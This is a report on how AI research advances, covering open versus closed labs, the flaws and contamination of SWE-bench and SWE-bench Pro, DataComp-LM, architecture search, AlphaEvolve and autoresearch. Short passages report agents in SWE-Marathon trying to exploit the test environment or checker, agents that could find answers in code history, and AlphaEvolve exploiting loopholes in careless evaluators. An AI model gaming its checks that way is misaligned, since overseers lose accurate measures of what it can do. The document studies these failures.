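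A short lag could have several causes. One is that ideas spread fast, as they did after R1. Another is that open developers train on closed models' outputs, which would let them follow the frontier closely but not lead it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs to the final phase of pre-training, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages the company collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The third possible cause is computing power. Both groups have bought more of it, so they could improve in parallel, with the poorer group some months behind.

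Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough check on this last explanation.

| Model | Version released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148.2 |
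| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | 150.0 |

DeepSeek gained 13 points in a year while its training compute rose by only 27%. Five months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about a tenth of the compute. More training compute cannot explain most of these gains, but better methods and data from stronger models can. The table leaves out the compute used for experiments and for reasoning models' long answers, so total compute may still matter a lot.

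R1-Zero is some evidence that copying is not the whole explanation. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, and R1-Zero improved by generating answers that a program checked. But its starting model had already been trained on web pages containing OpenAI's answers, and nobody has trained an equally strong model on text free of them. Ideas and copied outputs probably both shorten the lag, but the available data do not show which matters more.

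Nearly all the leading open-weight models come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which develop them in-house before releasing them. These companies also use public research. Moonshot, for example, used Muon, but it built Kimi K2.6 itself. A short lag between open and closed models therefore doesn't show that a wide community is setting the pace. If the lag stays constant, both are improving equally fast, which would also happen if one group were simply following the other.

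### What enters and leaves closed laboratories

The order of events is the best argument that closed laboratories now make most advances in-house. OpenAI had a working reasoning model before outsiders had a public recipe for one. Open models have since spent most of their time catching up, and their lag has grown slightly. The closed laboratories also have more chips for experiments and have become less willing to share. Meta, whose openness Donoho praised in 2023, launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only as an online service.

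But secrecy mainly stops ideas from leaving a laboratory, and employees of closed companies can still read every published paper, run every public program and hire the people who wrote them. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it would standardise on Meta's PyTorch. The transformer came from a public paper, and Mistral's closed model used DeepSeek's GRPO and corrections from ByteDance. Outsiders know what Mistral used only because the company chose to describe its training. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could have adopted the same corrections in the same month without anyone outside knowing.

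A lab may also have already found an improvement that outsiders later publish. A later, longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives a rare example. It discloses that DeepSeek used a far looser clipping limit than usual in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, because a tight limit wasted the training signal from many tokens, and it credits the idea to an employee, Zhibin Gou. Yu and colleagues had therefore spent part of their effort on a problem that DeepSeek had already dealt with in its own way. Their solution helped Mistral but probably taught DeepSeek little about clipping.

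If most public discoveries are like this one, outside research mainly speeds up the followers, and the frontier would move almost as fast without it. But if closed laboratories often learn of such fixes from public papers, outside research speeds up the frontier too. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case because they do not have dated records of what each laboratory had tried before the public paper appeared.

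## Benchmarks and datasets: SWE-bench and DataComp-LM

Closed laboratories report their models' scores on public benchmarks. The standard benchmark for coding was SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems that university researchers published in October 2023. OpenAI later helped repair it, then stopped using it, and has since withdrawn support for its successor too.

### From bug reports to a score

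Most open-source software is developed on GitHub, where users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. Anyone can offer a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

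A model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, but does not see the tests. It solves the task if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed. The original human fixes changed about 33 lines on average.

The best model in the first trial, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks. Part of the difficulty came from the set-up, in which a simple search program chose which files to show the model. In about 65% of tasks, the program found none of the files that needed changing. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

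Outside developers soon wrote better scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it search files, edit code and run programs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives GPT-4's results on an easier subset of 300 tasks: 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. This is good evidence that the benchmark helped cause progress, because the shared score let developers see which scaffolds were worth copying. But companies also wanted to sell coding tools, and would probably have built better scaffolds without SWE-bench, though more slowly.

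### The human-checked version

Many of the tasks were unfair. In one, a user complained that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the program to display a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of these faults.

OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers checked each task, and it was removed if any of them reported a serious problem. This deliberately strict rule removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

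GPT-4o's score roughly doubled, from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, with no change to the model or scaffold. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the removal of unfair tasks explains part of the increase. A chart that combines results from the two benchmarks can therefore show improvement where the model has not changed.

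### Saturation and withdrawal

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks were seriously flawed. In one, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

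That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10% after its own review, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks from the description alone, an honest score could not exceed about 84%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to a setting that the task did not mention but that a later version of the software had introduced. The likely cause is contamination, meaning that the training data included the test tasks or their solutions. Developers train models on public code, which includes every SWE-bench solution.

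OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. Other AI models graded how much the answers revealed, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could give the exact code change from a task's identification number alone.

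The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months, so contamination could be as large as the improvement people were trying to measure. The tasks don't necessarily explain that rise, since earlier models may have solved some of them too. Overly strict tests, by contrast, can hide real progress near the top of the scale. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

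*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) presented its benchmark as resistant to contamination. Deng and Da's employer, the data company Scale AI, built it from 41 projects and kept some of the 1,865 tasks private. OpenAI's questioning found fewer and milder signs of contamination in this benchmark. But the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers had judged 249 of the public tasks, or 34%, to be broken.

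For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The other faulty tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, mostly have tests or instructions that make correct solutions fail. A model that failed all of those could score at most about 75%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Either models guessed or remembered some of the hidden requirements, or the engineers judged some tasks too harshly.

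Other groups have also found problems. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, describes changing the official test environment so that agents could not find the answers in its record of past code changes. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reports that it found and fixed faults in the software it used to run the tasks.

The latest replacements are harder, but cheating remains a problem. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduces only 20 tasks, so solving one more raises a model's score by five points. Agents use an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. Leading agents solve fewer than 30% of the tasks, and in 13.8% of attempts they tried to exploit the test environment or the checking program instead of doing the work as intended.

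### How a test becomes a training target

A developer can train a model to do well on SWE-bench without showing it any of the test tasks. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 more issues and fixes from 37 other projects and used some of them to train CodeLlama, an open-weight model that had mostly produced placeholders or irrelevant code when asked to fix an issue. Given the right files, their larger version solved 91 of the 2,294 test tasks, while Claude 2 solved 110. CodeLlama was still much less capable than Claude 2 in general, but it had been trained on this kind of task.

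SWE-bench's training examples taught the model to imitate human fixes. A developer who also collects the projects' tests can use them to score a model's fixes in reinforcement learning. The procedure that produces a benchmark can therefore also produce thousands of training exercises in the same format. Training on them may improve a model's programming in general, its performance on this format, or both.

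Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from training on leaked answers. They don't consider it malpractice but show that it distorts comparisons between models. When they gave older and newer models the same task-specific training before testing, the newer models' apparent advantage largely disappeared.

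Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found something similar in mathematics. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with versions that other groups had trained further to improve its reasoning. In the groups' own reports, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Wang and Heckel then trained every model in the same two stages. First they used reinforcement learning with one solved problem, which mainly taught the expected format. Then they had each model answer the benchmark's questions many times and rewarded it for giving its most common answer. After this training, the gap almost vanished.

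Some of the versions they tested came from groups that had built on DeepSeek-R1, so part of the progress those groups reported may have reflected familiarity with the test. One exception, a model trained on R1's own solutions, kept a clear lead.

This result could also mean that the preparation, which is itself reinforcement learning, quickly taught the original model the same skill instead of revealing one it already had. Wang and Heckel showed that the gains carry over to questions held back from the preparation, which is evidence against simple memorisation but does not rule out this explanation. Whatever the reason, someone who uses a model without preparing it also benefits from the further training, so the result is a better guide to how much reasoning ability improved than to how useful the models became.

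### Why rankings can outlast scores

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (October 2026) that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models. Scores change a lot even between similar datasets, but the order of the models often stays the same.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether the ranking of model designs on ImageNet holds on other images. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it, and trained the important ImageNet designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Years of competition on ImageNet had therefore selected designs that were better on other images too.

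This helps to answer whether a benchmark causes progress or only records it. A team choosing between two versions of a model only needs to know which is better. If a faulty test fails both, the team loses a little information but can still choose correctly. Someone measuring the pace of progress needs to know how much better the new version is, and faulty tests can change that figure a lot. SWE-bench could therefore help developers improve their systems even while its scores poorly measured how fast those systems were improving. Any capability index that includes such scores has the same weakness.

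The argument is weaker for language models, as Hardt acknowledges in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. ImageNet entrants all trained on the same pictures, but language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed text, so a worse model can rank higher because it had more preparation for the test. He suggests giving all models the same preparation before testing them. Wang and Heckel's results support this. Their models ranked very differently on two sets of mathematics problems when tested directly, but much more consistently after the shared preparation. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, because adding a few weak models can change which strong model comes first.

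### A contest between datasets

In SWE-bench, the tasks stay fixed and developers change the model. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead fixed the model and the training code and had researchers change the data. Earlier groups had usually compared datasets using models that also differed in design or training compute, so nobody could tell which dataset was better.

The DataComp-LM team, from universities and companies including Apple and Toyota's research institute, published 240 trillion tokens of web text. An entrant chooses which documents to keep, trains a standard model on them, and tests it on 53 tasks. The contest has five sizes. The smallest takes 26 hours on one H100 chip, about $90 at the 2024 price used above for the speedrun, and the largest takes 7,300 hours, about $25,000. Small trials are useful because datasets that do well at one size tend to do well at others.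 Across ten methods, results at the smallest size had a correlation of 0.84 with results for a model 17 times as large.

Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments to give entrants a starting point. One set compared ways to filter the same web pages. The score is the average on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is all answers correct.

| How the filter chooses pages | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple rules and removal of duplicates only | 27.5 |
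| Pages that many other pages link to | 26.1 |
| Pages that a language model calls helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Pages that a simple word-based classifier rates highly | 30.2 |

The winning classifier uses only words and pairs of words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them ordinary web pages and half examples of good text. The good examples were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. In a larger test, these examples scored 3.5 points higher than the more usual mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Li and colleagues kept the 10% of pages that the classifier ranked highest.

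Some of researchers' assumptions about good training data were wrong. Adding Wikipedia, books and scientific papers improved weaker datasets but lowered the score of the best one by 1.2 points. People's ratings of documents were of little help in finding good training text.

The most quoted result is that a model trained on the new dataset performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. That figure reflects more than the filter, because Meta had trained its small model on 15 trillion tokens, long past the point where more text brings large gains, and Li and colleagues had added code and mathematics to their own data. The models they trained themselves give a fairer comparison. A model trained on 140 billion tokens of the new dataset scored 44.1, while one trained on twice as much of a rival open collection, FineWeb-Edu, scored 41.9. The better choice of pages therefore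 saved more than half the compute. The team also removed text that overlapped with two of the benchmarks and retrained the model. Its scores did not fall, so leaked questions probably did not cause the gain on those two.

DataComp-LM is no longer current, but later work has built on it. Li and colleagues name WebOrganizer, Nemotron-CC and OLMo 2 as successors. UltraFineWeb, the newest text collection in Patel and Han's 2026 comparison, also relies on a trained filter. Open researchers can therefore still compare and improve each other's data, but they cannot easily tell how far they are behind companies that keep their training text private.

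### Which decisions AI already makes

Li and colleagues' trained classifier rated more pages than any person could read and discarded 90% of them. People still chose the examples that defined good text, the share of pages to keep and the tasks used to compare filters. AI also writes some training material, such as Qwen3's synthetic exercises, which makes contamination harder to detect. Li and colleagues searched for test questions by matching their wording, which would miss any that a language model had rephrased.

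OpenAI's check of SWE-bench Pro gave AI a larger role. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents then ran tests and inspected the code of each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks to be broken. Engineers, five per task, separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken, so the agents and the researcher missed some faults that the engineers saw. But the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so neither group would have found a fault in the other 445.

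This is AI-assisted research, since people defined what counted as a fault and made the final decision. OpenAI thinks models have made such checks much cheaper, but it wants experienced software developers to write the next benchmarks. Better software may also not remove one limit on using AI to grade other models. Hardt reports that when the models under test are at least as good as the AI judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's errors helps no more than doubling the number of human-graded answers would.

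## Automated search for designs: from neural architecture search to AlphaEvolve

Researchers used programs to design neural networks long before language models could write code. Early programs evolved small networks by making random changes and keeping the ones that helped, but this was too slow for large networks. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google introduced neural architecture search, in which one network designs others and learns from how well they perform. It was the first serious attempt to have a machine design models that could compete with the best human-designed ones.

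### A network that designs networks

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a neural network, called the controller, to design other networks. To design an image-recognition network, the controller worked one layer at a time. For each layer, it chose the filter height and width (each 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers to take input from. Software then built the network, trained it on 45,000 small images, and measured its accuracy on another 5,000.

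That accuracy determined the controller's reward, R. For each design, reinforcement learning changed the controller's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log P

Here P is the probability the controller gave the design, ∇ log P is the change in parameters that would make the design more likely, and b is a running average of earlier results. Choices that led to an above-average network therefore became more likely, and the others less likely. DeepSeek's GRPO also compares results with an average.

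The search ran on 800 GPUs at once and trained 12,800 networks. It took two weeks according to one survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), and 28 days according to another, *AutoML* (2019), so it used either 11,200 or 22,400 days of GPU time.

The final network misclassified 3.65% of test pictures, compared with 3.46% for the best human-designed network. People contributed part of this result. The controller's best design had an error rate of 4.47%, and the rate fell to 3.65% after Zoph and Le added 40 filters to every layer. They had also decided where to put the pooling layers, which shrink the picture as it passes through the network.

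In a second experiment, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies to each word in turn. The menu allowed about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> different cells. The best one reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard collection of news text, compared with 66.0 for the best previous model. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Seven months later, other Google researchers published the transformer, which has no recurrent cell. The controller could not have found the transformer however long it searched, because the menu did not include attention.

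### Random search as a rival

Later methods use weight sharing to reduce the compute needed. They train one large set of parameters, and each candidate uses part of it instead of being trained from scratch. A whole search then takes about as much compute as fully training one network.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) kept the weight sharing but replaced the sophisticated search with random choice. For each small batch of text, their program picked a random design and updated only the parameters that design used. It then scored 2,000 random designs with the shared parameters, and the researchers retrained the best one from scratch. The table gives results on the same news text for networks of 22 to 25 million parameters.

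| Network | Who or what designed it | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's cell | Controller | 64.0 |
| ENAS, rerun | Controller with weight sharing | 58.6 |
| LSTM with better training | People | 57.3 |
| Random search, stopping weak candidates early | Random choice | 56.4 |
| DARTS | Search guided by gradients | 55.7 |
| Random search with weight sharing | Random choice | 55.5 |
| LSTM with a richer output layer | People | 54.4 |

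The comparison is unfair to Zoph and Le's cell because training methods had improved since 2016. But the cell had been an improvement on the LSTM, and researchers later got much better results from the LSTM than the cell had achieved by improving how they trained the LSTM.

Random search did not clearly win either. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their search with different random numbers, it reached only 56.5. On images, its average error was 2.85%, slightly worse than the 2.76% reported for DARTS. Still, random search nearly matched the leading methods with a similar amount of computation, even though it does not use earlier results to choose new candidates. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the 56.3 reported for ENAS, or exactly reproduce any of the 12 architecture-search papers they checked, all from major conferences in 2018 and 2019.

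Random search drew its designs from the same menu as DARTS. If random picks from a menu do almost as well as the best search, most of the quality must come from the menu and the training recipe, both of which people wrote. Search can still help. Zoph and Le's controller had beaten random search in their own test, and random picks would do much worse from a menu with more bad options.

### What the later searches found, and who used it

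Le's group at Google then searched for parts of language models. In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Le started from the transformer, made random changes, and gave longer training only to the variants that did well early on. The result, the Evolved Transformer, matched the large version of the original in translation with about 38% fewer parameters. Google used it in its 2020 chatbot Meena but returned to a more ordinary transformer for Meena's successor, LaMDA. Narang's team retested transformer modifications in 2021 and found no clear advantage for the Evolved Transformer.

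In 2021, So and colleagues published Primer, a design found by searching over lower-level operations, which let the program build new layers instead of picking ready-made ones. The search found two useful changes. One adds a short convolution inside the attention layers. The other modifies the activation function, the formula that a network applies to each number between layers. A common choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, and Primer also squares the positive ones. The researchers reported that a 1.9-billion-parameter model with these changes needed about a third of the usual training compute. Squared ReLU has spread further than the rest of Primer. The fifth NanoGPT speedrun record uses it, as do Nvidia's Nemotron-4 language models.

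Lion, from 2023, is an optimizer that Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google found by evolving short programs, starting from AdamW. If g is the gradient and m a running average of past gradients, Lion adjusts the parameters θ as follows:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign function turns every number into +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay (the λθ term) all parameters move by the same amount, the learning rate η. Lion saves memory by storing one running average per parameter, where AdamW stores two. The program the search found contained redundant steps, and the researchers simplified it by hand. Google used Lion to train a model that predicts clicks on search ads, and MosaicML used it to train its open language model MPT-7B. In Wen and colleagues' 2025 comparison of optimizers, Lion was not among the best.

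The most widely used product of automated search is probably Swish, an activation function that multiplies each number x by 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le found it in 2017. Noam Shazeer, also at Google, later built it into SwiGLU, which Meta's Llama models and many others use. But researchers had already proposed the same formula without a search, and Shazeer found that a version of SwiGLU with a human-designed function did about as well. Today's models would therefore be hardly any worse without the search.

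Search contributed more to image recognition. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold efficiency gain from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a 2019 network whose basic version came from automated search. Human-designed networks had already achieved a 25-fold gain by 2018, so EfficientNet added a factor of about 1.8.

Leading language models therefore use a few small parts found by automated search, but people came up with the designs behind the largest gains. One reason may be that people decided what the search program could change, how to score the result and when to stop, and they usually asked it to improve something that already existed.

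### How AlphaEvolve works

Language models removed the need for a menu. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can propose any change that someone can write as code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a second program, the evaluator, that gives any version a score. The starting program can be very crude.
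2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database to improve, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model writes edits, each consisting of a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies many ideas, and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new version. It can start with cheap tests and move on to expensive ones only if the version passes.
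5. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the most promising versions seed later rounds.

AlphaEvolve keeps several populations of programs that evolve separately, and it saves good programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones. If it kept only the highest-scoring program, it would soon be making small variations on one idea.

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a 2023 system from the same company that could rewrite only a single function and needed millions of attempts. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines across a program and needs only a few thousand attempts. This leaves more computation for scoring each candidate, and Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. In ablations on two mathematical problems, performance fell when they removed the evolutionary database and gave the model the same starting program every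 time. Performance also fell when they used only a small language model, which they tested on one of the problems.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 came from applying a 1969 method by the mathematician Volker Strassen twice. AlphaEvolve found the new procedure indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such procedures through 15 rounds of successful edits. The edits included familiar tricks, such as replacing Adam with AdamW and adding random noise, and changes more specific to the problem, such as a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values.

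AlphaEvolve does automated research within a task like this, but people still choose the task. It also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and improved on the best known answer in about 20% of them. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems where it improved on the best known answer, and advised on how to formulate them so that a program could score the answers.

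### What AlphaEvolve did for Google's own AI work

Google also used AlphaEvolve on the software and chips that run its models. It reports all of these results itself.

| Task | What the evaluator measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Wasted capacity in a simulator of past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power |
| Splitting up matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | Running time on real chips | 23% faster on average, 1% less training time |
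| Attention code for a model already in use | Running time, with checks against the original output | 32% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in a future chip | Area and power consumption | Removed some unnecessary bits |

The second result contributes most directly to building a new model. Chips can't multiply large matrices in one go, so the software cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the matrices' shape and the chip's memory, and AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule for choosing it. If the code now does 1.23 times as much work per second, it takes 19% less time. Since this shortened training by only 1%, the code must have taken about 5% of training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

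A 1% saving is small beside a year of algorithmic progress. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, put the yearly gain in efficiency at three- to sixfold. Training in 99% of the time is a gain of 1/0.99, or about 1.0101. At the threefold rate, the share of a year's progress is

ln(1.0101) / ln(3) ≈ 0.009

which is just over three days. At the sixfold rate it is two days. To match a threefold yearly gain, AlphaEvolve would have to find about 109 separate savings of this size every year. The usual estimates of algorithmic progress would not even register this one, because they count arithmetic operations and the new rule only makes the same operations run faster.

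The scheduling result is similar in size. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on computing hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar 1.5-fold, so total computing power has grown 3.75-fold a year. At that rate, it grows 0.7% in about two days. The scheduling gain is still worth a lot of money to a company as large as Google.

The circuit result needs more caution because, according to Novikov and colleagues, the design tools that Google runs later in the process found the same improvement independently. The finished chip would have been the same without AlphaEvolve, though Google Cloud, which offers it to businesses, advertises that AlphaEvolve "accelerated the design of our next-generation TPUs", Google's own AI chips.

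The time that engineers save may matter more for the pace of progress than the 1% speedup. Tuning this code used to take several months of dedicated engineering, and AlphaEvolve did it in days. Google can now retune its code for each new chip, and its engineers can work on something else. AlphaEvolve also runs on Gemini and speeds up Gemini's training, while better language models improve AlphaEvolve, which creates a feedback loop. At 1% per round, this is the weak kind of recursion and far too small for runaway growth.

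How much more AlphaEvolve could add depends partly on what drove past gains in efficiency, which researchers dispute. Genewein and colleagues attribute those gains largely to many small changes adding up. If they are right, a system that finds small improvements in days could in time produce much of the further progress. Gundlach and colleagues instead traced most of the gain to two big changes, the transformer and better-balanced training. AlphaEvolve has not produced anything comparable to either, and neither came from rewriting a program to improve an existing score.

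### Results since the first paper

Outsiders quickly built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on the system, lists three open frameworks: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. A fourth, *CodeEvolve* (2025), followed five months after Google's announcement. The paper reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and says that models anyone can download give good results for their cost. Its developers could not run AlphaEvolve themselves, so they could not give both systems the same budget. These projects are community iteration on a tool for automated research, and Google's detailed description of AlphaEvolve's loop made them possible.

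*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. As in Google's first experiments, a programmer supplies expert instructions, a first version of the code and the evaluator before the automated loop starts.

Setting up a task can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, describes many months of effort to find the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. The experts often discovered what they had failed to specify only when they saw the first results. Google's reduction from months to days applies to code whose score, running time, was obvious from the start. When the right score is unclear, automation shifts some of the human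 work from finding solutions to defining what counts as a good one.

### ASI-Arch and its 106 designs

In July 2025, Yixiu Liu and colleagues, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, made a bolder claim in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The title refers to the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016 with moves that surprised experts. The team's system, ASI-Arch, ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU hours, and they said it discovered 106 state-of-the-art designs for linear attention.

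Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention. One language model proposed a change and wrote the code, another fixed errors and ran the training, and a third analysed the results for the next round. The system also had access to about 100 human research papers.

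ASI-Arch covers more of the research process than neural architecture search did, and its language models could write new mechanisms freely. The evidence that its designs are better is much weaker. ASI-Arch first tested its ideas on models with about 20 million parameters, then retrained the promising designs at up to 340 million. Kimi K2 is about 3,000 times larger than that. The improvements over human designs were small, and the paper does not show that they hold at the scale of a leading model.

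Chance can also produce false discoveries. Suppose a system tries 1,773 designs that are all as good as the original, and random variation makes one in twenty score high enough to count as an improvement. The system would report about 89 discoveries. Retraining the winners, as the ASI-Arch team did, removes some of these false positives. But showing that all 106 designs are real improvements would require training each one several times with different random seeds. Owen and Bye's agents had the same problem.

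The score was also partly subjective, because it combined the loss and benchmark results with a language model's rating of how novel and well made each design was. The team also had a language model trace where the ideas came from. The model attributed about half to the human papers, most of the rest to the system's earlier experiments, and at most about a tenth to neither.

Large developers have since adopted linear attention, but with human designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released two months after the ASI-Arch paper, uses Gated DeltaNet, one of the designs that ASI-Arch claimed to beat. Moonshot's Kimi Linear refines the same design. Two or three months is too short for a company to test and adopt a new architecture, so these choices are weak evidence about the quality of ASI-Arch's 106 designs. They do show that human design work was also moving quickly.

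### The need for a cheap and reliable score

The strongest results of automated search all come from problems where a computer can score attempts quickly and reliably. A matrix multiplication procedure is either correct or not, and a program's running time takes seconds to measure. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that require manual experiments. Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun are well suited, because the fixed scoring rules that Donoho values for human competitors work equally well for automated search.

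Scoring each attempt has to take little computing because most attempts fail. A few thousand attempts at 100 hours each come to several hundred thousand hours of computing, which a large company can afford. A few thousand full training runs of a leading model, at tens of millions of dollars or more each, would cost tens of billions. Searches for better architectures therefore have to rely on small models and short runs, which can rank designs wrongly. When Li and Talwalkar trained four DARTS designs, the one with the lowest error after 100 passes through the data had the highest after 600.

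The score has to be reliable because a search exploits any gap between what the score measures and what people want. Tao has reported that AlphaEvolve exploits loopholes in carelessly written evaluators, for example by offering degenerate solutions or relying on lenient treatment of rounding errors. In mathematics, an expert can usually spot this and tighten the rules. This is harder when the score is a small model's loss and the goal is a better large model, because nobody knows how well the small model's loss predicts the large model's performance until someone has trained the large model.

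## AI agents that run training experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent improve the training of a language model by running hundreds of short experiments. Like AlphaEvolve, it needs a score that a computer can measure. But where AlphaEvolve uses an evolutionary algorithm, autoresearch has an ordinary coding agent look at the results so far and decide what to try next.

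### How autoresearch works

According to the website Garry's List, the whole system is three files. One prepares the data and never changes. Another contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop in about 630 lines of code, and the agent may edit any of it. In the last file, a person tells the agent in plain English how to go about the research. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It edits the training script.
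2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU.
3. It measures the loss on text that the model has not seen.
4. It keeps the edit if the loss fell, and otherwise restores the previous version.

Five-minute training runs allow the agent to do about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Because every run takes the same time, the agent can directly compare models of different sizes. The fixed time also favours models that learn fastest in five minutes on the chip being used, which may not be the best models for longer training.

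In one run that Karpathy published, the agent tried 83 changes and kept 15. It halved the amount of text per training step, so that more steps fit into the five minutes. It also raised two learning rates, lengthened the final phase in which the learning rate falls, and made most attention layers attend to fewer previous tokens. These are all settings of the kind researchers have long tuned by hand or with simpler software.

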